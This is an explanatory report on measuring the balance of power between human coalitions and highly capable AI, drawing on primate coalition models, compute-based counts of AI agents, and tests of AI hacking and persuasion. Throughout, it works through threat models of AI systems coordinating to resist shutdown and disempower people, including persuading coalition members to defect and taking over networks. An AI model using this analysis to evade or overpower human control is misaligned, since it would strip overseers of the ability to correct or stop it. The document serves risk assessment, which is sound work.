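# Measuring the balance of power between human coalitions and highly capable AI

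## The question and the quantities that conflict models need

The balance of power between two sides is an estimate of which would get its way if they came into conflict. Governments have made such estimates about one another for centuries, but the balance between people and highly capable AI systems is a newer subject. The questions here are who would prevail if the two wanted incompatible things, and what someone would have to measure beforehand to answer that.

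If several governments and a few large companies decided to shut down a set of AI systems, and the systems acted together to keep running, the outcome would depend on how many copies were running and what they could do to networks, machines and people's opinions. It would also depend on how much of the economy would stop without the systems, how hard it is to permanently disable a data centre or a government, and whether the governments and companies could agree on a plan and stick to it. The question is conditional, so asking it does not commit anyone to the view that AI will be hostile.

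A *human coalition* is a set of people, firms or states acting together against an opponent, along with any machines they control. The *AI side* is the AI system or systems acting together in the conflict, whether one model, many copies of it or several different models. *Power* is a side's chance of getting what it wants despite the other side's resistance; in models of war, it is the probability of winning. Most people would like to know the *threshold*, the level of AI strength above which a given human coalition can no longer restrain the AI side.

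Some of the simplest models that yield such a threshold come from the study of animals, because primatologists also need to explain how weaker animals in some species jointly restrain stronger ones. Male bonobos are bigger than females, yet *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that males gave way in an average of 61% of 1,786 recorded conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities, with a range of 18% to 100% depending on the community and the year. Females aimed 85% of their coalitions at males, and they ranked higher where they formed coalitions more often. The evidence for that last link is good but not conclusive, because it rests on only fifteen community-years of data and the link weakens under one of the two statistical specifications the researchers used.

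Greater numbers do not make up for every gap in strength. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) compared 121 primate species in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*. They found that either sex can be dominant when males are moderately larger, but that dominance shifts quickly to males once they are more than 50% heavier.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes early human communities in which the whole group formed a coalition that watched would-be bullies and used force against them if necessary. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated how such an arrangement could begin. In their model, fifteen selfish males gradually became better at gossiping, and so at planning against whoever was on top. Below a certain level of skill, a single male always ruled. Above it, all fifteen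 began to rule together, at first intermittently and then permanently. No coalition of intermediate size ever ruled. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, also found an abrupt shift, using a different model. If real balances of power behave this way, a small error in one input can put a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold.

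### Ihara's three-player model

*Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) describes a small model of three animals, X, Y and Z, with *fighting strengths* x > y > z. Fighting strength is what a party brings to a contest, which biologists call resource-holding potential. Two of the animals, chosen at random, come into conflict. The third, knowing everyone's strength, then decides whether to help either of them or stay out.

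If F, with strength f, fights G, with strength g, and nobody intervenes, F wins with probability

f / (f + g).

An animal three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three fights in four. A *contest function* is a formula that turns two strengths into a probability of winning. The one used here is the most basic, and in others the same lead in strength gives the stronger side a higher chance of winning.

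If H, with strength h, comes in on F's side, the pair fights with strength s(f + h), and its chance of beating G becomes

s(f + h) / (s(f + h) + g).

The multiplier s is the *synergy coefficient*, the ratio of a coalition's actual strength to the sum of its members' strengths. At s = 1, strengths simply add. Above 1, the members gain from working together, for instance by dividing the labour. Below 1, they lose strength to poor coordination, and Ihara points out that adding a helper can then make a team weaker. If a fighter of strength 10 takes on a partner of strength 1 at s = 0.8, their combined strength is only 8.8. No sensible fighter would accept that partner, which is a hint that s is unlikely to be the same for every possible team.

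A winner gains a benefit b, and a loser, or each member of a losing coalition, loses c. The ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain is k = c/b. Staying out has a payoff of zero. When every winner receives the full benefit, a helper with probability w of winning has an expected payoff of bw − c(1 − w), which is positive exactly when the odds of winning, w/(1 − w), are greater than k. At k = 2, joining makes sense only if the odds of winning are better than two to one.

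Ihara analyzes three versions, which differ in how much of the benefit b each member of the winning coalition gets. In the first, each member gets all of b, which roughly fits a fight over status. In the second, the members split b equally. In the third, they split it in proportion to their strengths, as they would if they competed with each other for it.

The first two versions never produce the alliance that matters most here, the two weaker players against the strongest. The reason is simple. If Y's share is the same whoever its partner is, Y does better with the partner more likely to win, and that is X. Only in the third version does a strong ally have a drawback, since it takes more of the prize. Y may then prefer Z, but only if

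s > 1 + 2k.

The weak pair must be more than 1.4 times as strong as the sum of its members' strengths when k = 0.2, and more than three times as strong when k = 1. Meeting this necessary condition makes the alliance possible for only some combinations of strengths.

Other models of the same triangle predict different alliances. In a 2007 model by Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, which Ihara reviews, each animal knows only its own strength, and only the two weakest can form a pair. In a 2009 model by Stamatopoulos and colleagues, any pair can form, depending on the strengths. Ihara's earlier model, from 2020, yields only alliances of the weak against the strong. The last two models both assume perfect information and rational choice, but their predictions differ because of details such as who gets to approach whom.

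In field observations, weak parties sometimes combine against a strong one, but not consistently enough to treat this as the default. Ihara tabulates nineteen sets of observations of male primates, covering about 2,400 coalitions. Roughly 18% were upward coalitions, in which lower-ranking males combined against a higher-ranking one, while nearly half were higher-ranking males combining against a lower-ranking one. These pooled figures are rough because one study of bonnet macaques supplies half the total. The share of upward coalitions ranged from 3% in one group of rhesus macaques to 62% in one community of chimpanzees.

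Ihara built this model for primates competing over mates and rank. Treating X as an AI is an analogy, and parts of it fit badly. The animals know each other's strengths, but people facing a new AI system would have to guess at its strength. X is a single animal, while the AI side may be thousands of copies, which would make it a coalition with its own synergy coefficient. A bystander in the model loses nothing whoever wins, which may be quite wrong for a conflict over who runs a society.

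One feature that carries over well is the third party's freedom to back the strong side. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligent AI, uses the case of Hernán Cortés, who brought down the Aztec empire with a small expeditionary force partly by allying with peoples the empire had subjected. An estimate that put the inhabitants of Mexico on one side and the Spaniards on the other would have had the sides wrong, however well it measured their strengths.

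### Ten people against one opponent

Human coalitions have more than two members, so the formulas need to be extended. The extension below is this report's, not Ihara's. It changes only the number of allies and keeps the contest function and payoffs of the first version, in which every winner gets the full benefit.

Suppose ten people, each of strength 1, face an AI of strength g. They coordinate imperfectly, with s = 0.8, so together they fight with strength 8 and their odds of winning are 8 to g. Losing would harm each of them twice as much as winning would benefit them, so k = 2. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the odds are better than 2 to 1, so g must be below s·10/k = 4.

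At g = 4 the coalition would win 8 times in 12, or two times in three, yet members who weighed only their own gains and losses would have no reason to fight. The odds become even only at g = 8, so the ten would not fight an AI with a strength between 4 and 8, even though they could probably beat it.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on the stakes and on how the winners share the prize:

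| | AI strength g | Coalition's chance of winning at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Odds are even | 8 | 50% |
| Joining stops paying: full benefit to each member, k = 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Joining stops paying: full benefit to each member, k = 0.5 | 16 | 33% |
| Joining stops paying: ten members split one benefit, k = 2 | 0.4 | 95% |

The rows differ in how willing people are to fight, even though nobody's strength changes. In the third row, people have little to lose, so they keep fighting an opponent that will probably beat them. In the last row, ten people divide the prize, and each share is so small that they will fight only an opponent weaker than any one of them.

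Biologists have expressed this distinction as two conditions on a coalition, either of which can hold without the other. In *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004) required a coalition to be profitable, meaning that every member gains by joining. The other condition, as Ihara explains it, is that the coalition be feasible, meaning strong enough to defeat the top-ranking male.

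*A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) treats a coalition's strength as the sum of its members' shares of the available matings, and assumes that each male's share is a fixed fraction smaller than that of the male ranked just above him. If the drop is half or more at each step, no coalition of lower-ranking males is possible at any size, because all of them together cannot match the top male. Even when the drop is exactly half, their shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of his, which never add up to his full share.

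Besides lost time and the risk of injury, Pandit and van Schaik count the effort of bringing a coalition together. They subtract an amount for this effort from each member's payoff, and the amount grows with the number of pairs in the coalition. For exploration, they set it at 0.004 of the group's total payoff per pair. Each member therefore loses 0.004 of the total in a coalition of two, which has one pair, and 0.18 in a coalition of ten, which has 45. The larger loss is about twice an average male's share in the group of eleven that they study. Viable coalitions become clearly smaller when the model includes this loss.

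The ten-person example has so far given the benefit of winning only to those who join, which hides the problem of people standing by while others fight. Suppose instead that a win benefits everyone, members or not, and that g = 4. Nine people already in the fight have a 64.3% chance of winning, and a tenth raises it to 66.7%. For that gain of 2.4 percentage points, the tenth person accepts a one-in-three chance of suffering the loss c, which is worthwhile only if k is below about 0.07. If defeat would harm bystanders as much as fighters, joining is always worthwhile, because it improves a person's odds without adding to what they stand to lose. The decision to join therefore depends on the *extra* loss from having fought. An opponent that could spare bystanders, and credibly promise to do so, would have an advantage that no measure of its strength would capture.

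Finally, s may change as a coalition grows. Calmettes and Weiss multiply the members' summed strength by a communication factor that falls with group size N, in proportion to 1/(1 + (N/150)²) in their main runs. The 150 is a rough estimate of how many people can keep up enough gossip to trust one another, and they chose the exponent arbitrarily. Fifteen people lose about 1% of their potential strength to this factor, and 150 people lose half. If all members are equally strong, the formula gives 1,500 people exactly the same combined strength as fifteen. Real armies are far larger, and chains of command are one way around the limit. Calmettes and Weiss note that chiefs and kings commonly reappear when bands merge into tribes and states. Still, a value of s measured on a committee of ten can't be applied to an alliance of nations.

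### From the formulas to a list of inputs

Each symbol in the model stands for something that somebody would have to estimate.

Conflict models first need the fighting strength of each side. Because the AI side may also be a group, the fuller version of the contest multiplies each side's summed strength by its own s and compares the results. Eight AI copies, each of strength 1, that lose nothing to poor coordination are an even match for the ten people above.

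The next quantities are the stakes, b, and *economic leverage*, which is what the other side would lose if you withdrew your work, goods or resources, compared with what you would lose. Researchers who study animal behaviour distinguish leverage from force. *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* reserves the word "dominance" for power that comes from an advantage in physical force and "leverage" for power that comes from an economic advantage. Huchard and colleagues add that leverage requires holding something desirable that others cannot simply take. Both kinds of power also appear in research on people, where Zeng et al., in *Dominance in humans*, describe individuals yielding to those who can harm them or withhold benefits from them.

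Leverage lowers the threshold even if nobody uses it as a threat. Suppose the ten people rely on the AI for work they cannot replace, and losing this work would cancel half of what they gain by winning. Their b halves and k rises from 2 to 4. The AI is no stronger than before, but the strength at which they stop being willing to fight it falls from 4 to 2.

The cost of losing, c, depends largely on *killability*, which is how easily an opponent can destroy or permanently disable a party, and how much the attacker loses in doing so. Hobbes rested his case for human equality on the fact that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. In *Zoon Politikon*, Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm similarly argue that lethal hunting weapons, together with people's dependence on one another, undermined the standard dominance hierarchy among early hominins. Killability also determines whether a victory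 lasts. In Ihara's model, a fight ends once one side wins, but an AI system with a working copy elsewhere may lose a data centre and still continue the conflict.

The last input is *coordination capacity*, a side's ability to agree on a plan, keep its members to it and act in time. It determines both s and how many of the ten turn up, a number the formula takes as given. The two effects multiply, so if only six of the ten turn up and work together at s = 0.6, the coalition's strength is 3.6 rather than 8.

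### Resources, abilities and outcomes

Nobody can measure any of these inputs directly, so people use *proxies*, measurable things such as a test score or a count of chips that stand in for them. To use a proxy properly, one has to know how closely it corresponds to the quantity it stands for.

*Measuring National Power* (Treverton and Jones, 2005), a report for the think tank RAND, distinguishes three levels of state power. The first is the state's resources, such as population and economic output. The second is how well it converts those resources into abilities it can use, such as skill in combat. The third is whether it gets its way in a particular dispute. Treverton and Jones call the third level the most elusive and the one policymakers care about most, since it depends on what the power is for and whom it is against.

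These levels apply to AI with little adjustment. Chips, electricity and *inference compute* (the computing capacity used to run trained models) are resources. Breaking into a computer network and persuading a stranger to do something are abilities. If an AI system keeps running when a coalition of governments wants it shut down, that is an outcome.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, names two mistakes that come from confusing power with resources or results. The "vehicle fallacy" mistakes resources for power, and the "exercise fallacy" mistakes successful results for power. Kitchen illustrates the second with the Vietnam War, in which the United States failed to get what it wanted, though hardly anyone concludes that it was the less powerful country. On this view, power is a capacity, a probability of prevailing in a given setting, which is close to what a contest function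 calculates.

Strength in such a function, however, is just the odds of winning. If F beats G three times in four, then f is three times g. The way to measure strength is therefore to watch many fights. Surbeck and colleagues could do this with bonobos, working out who outranked whom from records of who gave way. There is no comparable series of contests between human coalitions and AI systems, so anyone who wants a value for g must estimate it from resources and abilities, and the two fallacies can arise at that step.

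Tests of AI hacking show how large the gap can be between measuring an AI's ability and measuring its power against an opponent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on simulated networks built by experts, and a model that gets from first access to the end of the attack chain has demonstrated a real ability. But AISI notes that these networks have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. A human coalition would supply all three, so the tests measure what the attacker can do when the other side's strength is near zero.

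Even an AI system's abilities are hard to summarize in one number, because they are so uneven. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. It scores lower as an *agent*, an AI system that carries out many-step tasks on its own with software tools or machines. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer use.

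AI performance is also uneven within a single field. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of those rated medium, 39% of those rated hard and none of those in the top, "elite" class. Because the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the human difficulty ratings do not put the tasks in the right order for it, and its score at one level is a poor guide to its score at the next.

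How much this matters depends on how the parts of a conflict fit together. Suppose a conflict has a digital part and a physical part, which are independent. The AI side is three times as strong as the humans in the digital part and a third as strong in the physical part, so it wins the digital part three times in four and the physical part one time in four. It prevails 3 times in 16 if it must win both parts, and 13 times in 16 if winning either is enough. With the human coalition's strength set at 1, the single value of g that reproduces the result is about 0.23 in the first case and about 4.3 in the second.

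## Counting AI systems against human numbers

Someone who wants a first value for g can start by counting heads. If an AI system can do what a person at a computer can do, each running copy adds roughly one person to its side, and the balance of power starts out as a comparison of populations. The estimate is a division:

number of AI workers = compute available / compute needed per worker.

Both inputs are hard to settle. The first depends on which chips are counted, which could be the chips that trained one model, all those a company uses to run its models, or every AI chip in the world. Chips also run well below their rated speed, so the estimate needs a utilization rate. For the second input, some researchers estimate how much computation a human brain does and assume that an AI worker needs the same. Others estimate the number of *tokens* in a day's work and multiply it by the computation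 needed for each token. Tokens are the pieces of text, about three quarters of a word each, that language models read and write.

### Estimates from training runs

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, made these numbers part of the debate about conflict. Karnofsky imagined that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, and took his compute estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. In that report's framework, training a system takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since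 the copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to an existing model. Davidson estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. GPT-4 uses about 10¹² operations to produce each token. The same chips could therefore produce three million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

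The number of copies a developer can run rises with each generation of model. A model with ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on ten times the data, needs a hundred times the compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so its developer has enough chips to run ten times as many copies. Davidson's sequence goes from 300,000 copies to 3 million and then 30 million. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, assuming that better software would keep running costs flat as models grew.

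AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projects fewer but much faster workers. It estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If speed and numbers trade off one for one, they would do the work of 50 million people.

### From chips to workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI asked the narrower question of how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks that its models could already do.

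Denain and colleagues start with the roughly 480,000 *H100-equivalents* of chips that OpenAI used to run its models. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At full speed, OpenAI's chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Denain and colleagues assume the chips achieve 5–30% of that. At 12%, for example, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.

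The estimate is for GPT-5, which probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 500 billion, OpenAI's chips would produce 20 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage gives the same total. ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is about 16 trillion tokens, and software developers' use of the model added about 4 trillion more.

How many tokens make a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to get the same thing done. On software tasks that the research organization METR had compared with human working times, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for an hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. The choice moves the result by a factor of more than thirty:

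| Tokens per day's work | Workers from 20 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 83 million |
| 800,000 (GPT-5, low end) | 25 million |
| 8 million (GPT-5, high end) | 2.5 million |

Denain and colleagues combine the approaches and get a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Their one-line summary gives "tens of millions", which fits the upper rows better than the median. The inputs allow an even wider range, since the same 480,000 chips would support about a billion workers with the most favourable value of each input and about 850,000 with the least favourable.

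The brain-based method gives a count of about 100,000, one-seventieth of the 7 million. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would take about that many brains to perform 10²⁵ operations a day.

The head count also depends on how fast each copy runs, even when the total amount of work is fixed. Twenty trillion tokens a day is about 230 million per second, which OpenAI could divide among 23 million copies running at ten tokens per second or 2.3 million running at a hundred. The smaller group would do the same amount of work but finish each job in a tenth of the time, which could matter a lot in a conflict where each side has to respond to the other. In practice, very fast service reduces total output somewhat, because chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together.

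AI's speed advantage also varies by task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a base figure of 6.8 million digital employees, which rises to the equivalent of 68 to 680 million people for writing code and documents once speed is included. It applies no speed advantage for operating ordinary desktop software, partly because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

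### Why memory sets the limit

The largest of these estimates, from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents running the most capable models. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the method, which starts from memory shipments rather than operations. Epoch took projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged alongside the processor in an AI chip. It then calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 manufacturers could build, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

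Memory limits the supply of AI chips. The four largest chip designers bought more than 90% of the world's memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so making more AI chips requires producing more memory.

Memory also limits how many agents each chip can run at once. To produce its next token, a language model draws on stored intermediate results for everything earlier in the session, called the key-value cache. The cache shares the chip's fast memory with the model and grows with the length of the session. Agents have long sessions, full of files, program outputs and their own earlier steps. If a chip has 300 gigabytes of memory, the model occupies 100 and each session needs 4, the chip can hold 50 agents. If sessions grow to 20 gigabytes, it can hold only 10, though its processor is as fast as before. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how a chip can fall short of both its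 computing speed and its data-transfer speed because it has run out of memory.

Long sessions can also make token counts misleading. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of what the agents processed was material they had already read. Dividing such a total by a person's thinking speed would count this rereading as work.

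Raw computing speed has therefore become a poor guide to how fast the potential AI population is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A better proxy may be coming from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which replays the recorded work of coding agents on different hardware and measures how many agents each system can serve per megawatt. This single measurement replaces the utilization rate, the operations per token and the memory arithmetic.

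Li and Bye then convert agents into equivalent workers by comparing only hours worked. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person in a 40-hour job, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware would support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents the figure of nearly 2 billion agents as an upper bound. All of these estimates are for what the chips could do once installed, and Li and Bye warn that building the data centres could take longer.

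### Why the estimates are so far apart

The 8 billion full-time workers of the DeepSeek calculation are 80,000 times the 100,000 brain-equivalents of 2025. Uncertainty about the number of chips explains little of this gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and such estimates are based on financial reports and company disclosures.

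Much more depends on what people choose to count. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models were a few percent of that 15 million, and Epoch's later estimate adds two more years of rapidly growing production. Basing the comparison on tokens instead of the brain multiplied the 2025 result by 70. Using DeepSeek's model instead of a top model multiplies the 2026 result by 11 to 58, though DeepSeek's is somewhat less capable. Counting nights and weekends adds another factor of 4.2. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling quickly, so any count goes out of date within months.

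For a conflict, the choice of model is the most troublesome of these. The same hardware can give a strength of 1.9 billion or 33 million, depending on which model it runs. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how many agents running the weaker model are worth one running the stronger. For some jobs, the weaker agents may be unable to match a stronger one, however many there are.

### From possible workers to fighting strength

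Denain and colleagues say that the 7 million AI workers in their estimate could not take over 7 million people's jobs, because people can do many things that the models cannot do with any amount of compute. Newer models can do more, but their abilities are still uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's test scores show. If agents can carry out only nineteen steps of a twenty-step plan, doubling the number of agents does not enable them to carry out the twentieth.

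Copies may also fail together. If a single attempt to break into a system has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance that at least one will work. But if every copy overlooks the same thing, the extra attempts don't help, and the chance stays at 1%. Real agents are somewhere in between, because different instructions and random variation lead them to try different things. How independent they are strongly affects g, but a head count doesn't measure it. The problem is smaller when the work divides naturally, as when a million copies each check a different program for flaws.

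Even then, someone or something has to divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that this coordination could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers. In terms of Ihara's model, the AI side's synergy coefficient may fall as the side grows, as the human side's may. But copies have an advantage over human workers, because a developer can pass on what one copy learns to all the rest.

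People own and operate most of the chips, which also complicates the count. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the firm that trains a model is often not the one that could cut its power. Whether cutting the power would work is a separate question about killability. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A coalition without the United States would have direct authority over little more than a quarter of that hardware.

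The agents on those chips do not belong to one side either. They run different models for different customers, and a hardware estimate does not imply that they would act together. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the world's chips could support 100 million agents, these three developers would have had room for about 8 million each on average. By the 2025 estimate, OpenAI used around 44% of its compute to run models and the rest for training and experiments. At that rate, the average developer of the three would have run fewer than 4 million agents, though a developer, or an AI system that had taken over its chips, could switch the remaining compute to running agents.

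These shares are changing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced regular estimates for five leading developers, which should make this part of the calculation less uncertain.

Karnofsky argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments, so that no one is strong enough to bring down civilization, offers little protection if the AIs have goals different from people's and are willing to coordinate with one another. The important comparison is then between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to take down civilization using only the internet.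 If something with human-like skills and comparable numbers wanted to disempower humanity, that would be a "civilization-level problem".

The numerical part of that argument has held up well. Enough hardware to supply as many hours of work as several hundred million people could ship by the end of 2027, nine years before Karnofsky's date. The argument depends more on its claims about skill and unity, and the contest function shows how much unity matters.

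Let the human coalition have H workers and let the world's agents be worth N workers, of which a share p joins the AI side. If people can still use the others, the odds are even when pN = H + (1 − p)N, so

p = 1/2 + H/(2N).

If the remaining agents drop out, perhaps because nobody dares to trust them, the odds are even at p = H/N. The table takes H to be the 100 million American knowledge workers and assumes that an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, that strengths simply add and that neither side loses anything to poor coordination:

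| Share of agents the AI side needs for even odds | N = 140 million | N = 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| People can use the other agents | 86% | 57% |
| The other agents drop out | 71% | 14% |

In the first row, the AI side needs more than half of the agents, however many there are, while in the second the share it needs shrinks as N grows. At the larger N, a coalition would gain more from being able to verify which of its own agents were reliable than from doubling its human workforce, which would raise the 14% only to 29%.

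Karnofsky's scenario, in which even most of the AIs that people turn to for help are working against them, is close to p = 1. The AI side would then have a 58% chance of winning at the smaller N and an 88% chance at the larger. Against a human coalition ten times the size, those chances would fall to 12% and 41%.

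## Tests of AI in hacking, persuasion and physical work

A head count assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. That may be roughly right for writing code and badly wrong for repairing a generator. Another way to estimate fighting strength is to test the abilities a conflict would call for, one domain at a time, and compare the results with what people can do. There are large recent tests of hacking and persuasion. Physical work and strategic judgment would also matter. No test in these four domains is a contest between a human coalition and an AI side, so interpreting a score requires knowing how much the test differs from a real conflict and whether the difference makes the score too high or too low.

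### Hacking

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or programs can attack without harming anyone. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed only by finding an unintended weakness.

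AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in the Zero Energy range without human help in every completed run (11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

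When one model scores zero on a test and the next scores 100%, the scores show which model is better but not by how much. Time and cost are more informative here. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer model is cheaper only because it is faster. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

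Some of the test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public could not do. Safeguards presumably would not hold back an AI side in a conflict, however, so this is the right setting for the present question. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. All 23 successes were on one network, Zero Energy, so they show that the result is repeatable there but are little evidence of how the models would do on another network.

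The lack of defenders is the most important of these, and there is some evidence about how much defenders would matter. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. On evasion, which an attacker needs when someone is watching, the two models scored about the same, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but Irregular's tests do not suggest that it got any better at avoiding detection.

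Active defenders can still lose, though. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of sending its own human attack team against two organizations that run critical infrastructure, with their real security staff on duty. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organization caught the first intrusion and took the affected machines off the network within 20 minutes, while staff at the other never responded. The attackers took control of both networks and reached the systems that each organization had named as its most sensitive.

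CISA's exercise is the closest thing to a human baseline for Zero Energy. It suggests that skilled people could already do to real, staffed networks roughly what the Astra models did to an unstaffed one. The models' advantages over people are their low price and their ability to run many attempts at once.

Evaluators still disagree about how well the best-defended systems can withstand AI attacks. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI now believes its results support the rating for both models. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The assessment depends heavily on what counts as hardened. Zero Energy follows many of the recommended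 practices for a company network, but a military command system or a nuclear plant's control room may be much harder to break into, and a coalition would most need to keep control of systems like these.

A hacking score also depends on the software used with the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Adding a cheap piece of software to the weaker models then closed the gap. Estimates of g based on the first ranking would have been far too low for most of the models. An untested combination of model and software could be stronger than any in the published results, so such scores are better read as a lower bound than as a best guess.

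### Persuasion

Persuasion could change a conflict by shrinking the coalition against the AI, without making the AI's side any stronger. Against an AI of strength 3.5, the ten people from the earlier example, with s = 0.8 and k = 2, have odds of 8 to 3.5, or about 2.3 to 1, so fighting is worthwhile. If the AI persuades two of them to stay at home, the other eight have a combined strength of 6.4 and odds of about 1.8 to 1. Joining is then no longer worthwhile for any of them, and the coalition dissolves without a fight.

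The best evidence on whether AI could persuade people better than humans can comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

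Relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and members of the public by 4.7. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

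The advantage comes largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and this number predicted persuasive effect very closely across the human and AI groups tested. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more of them.

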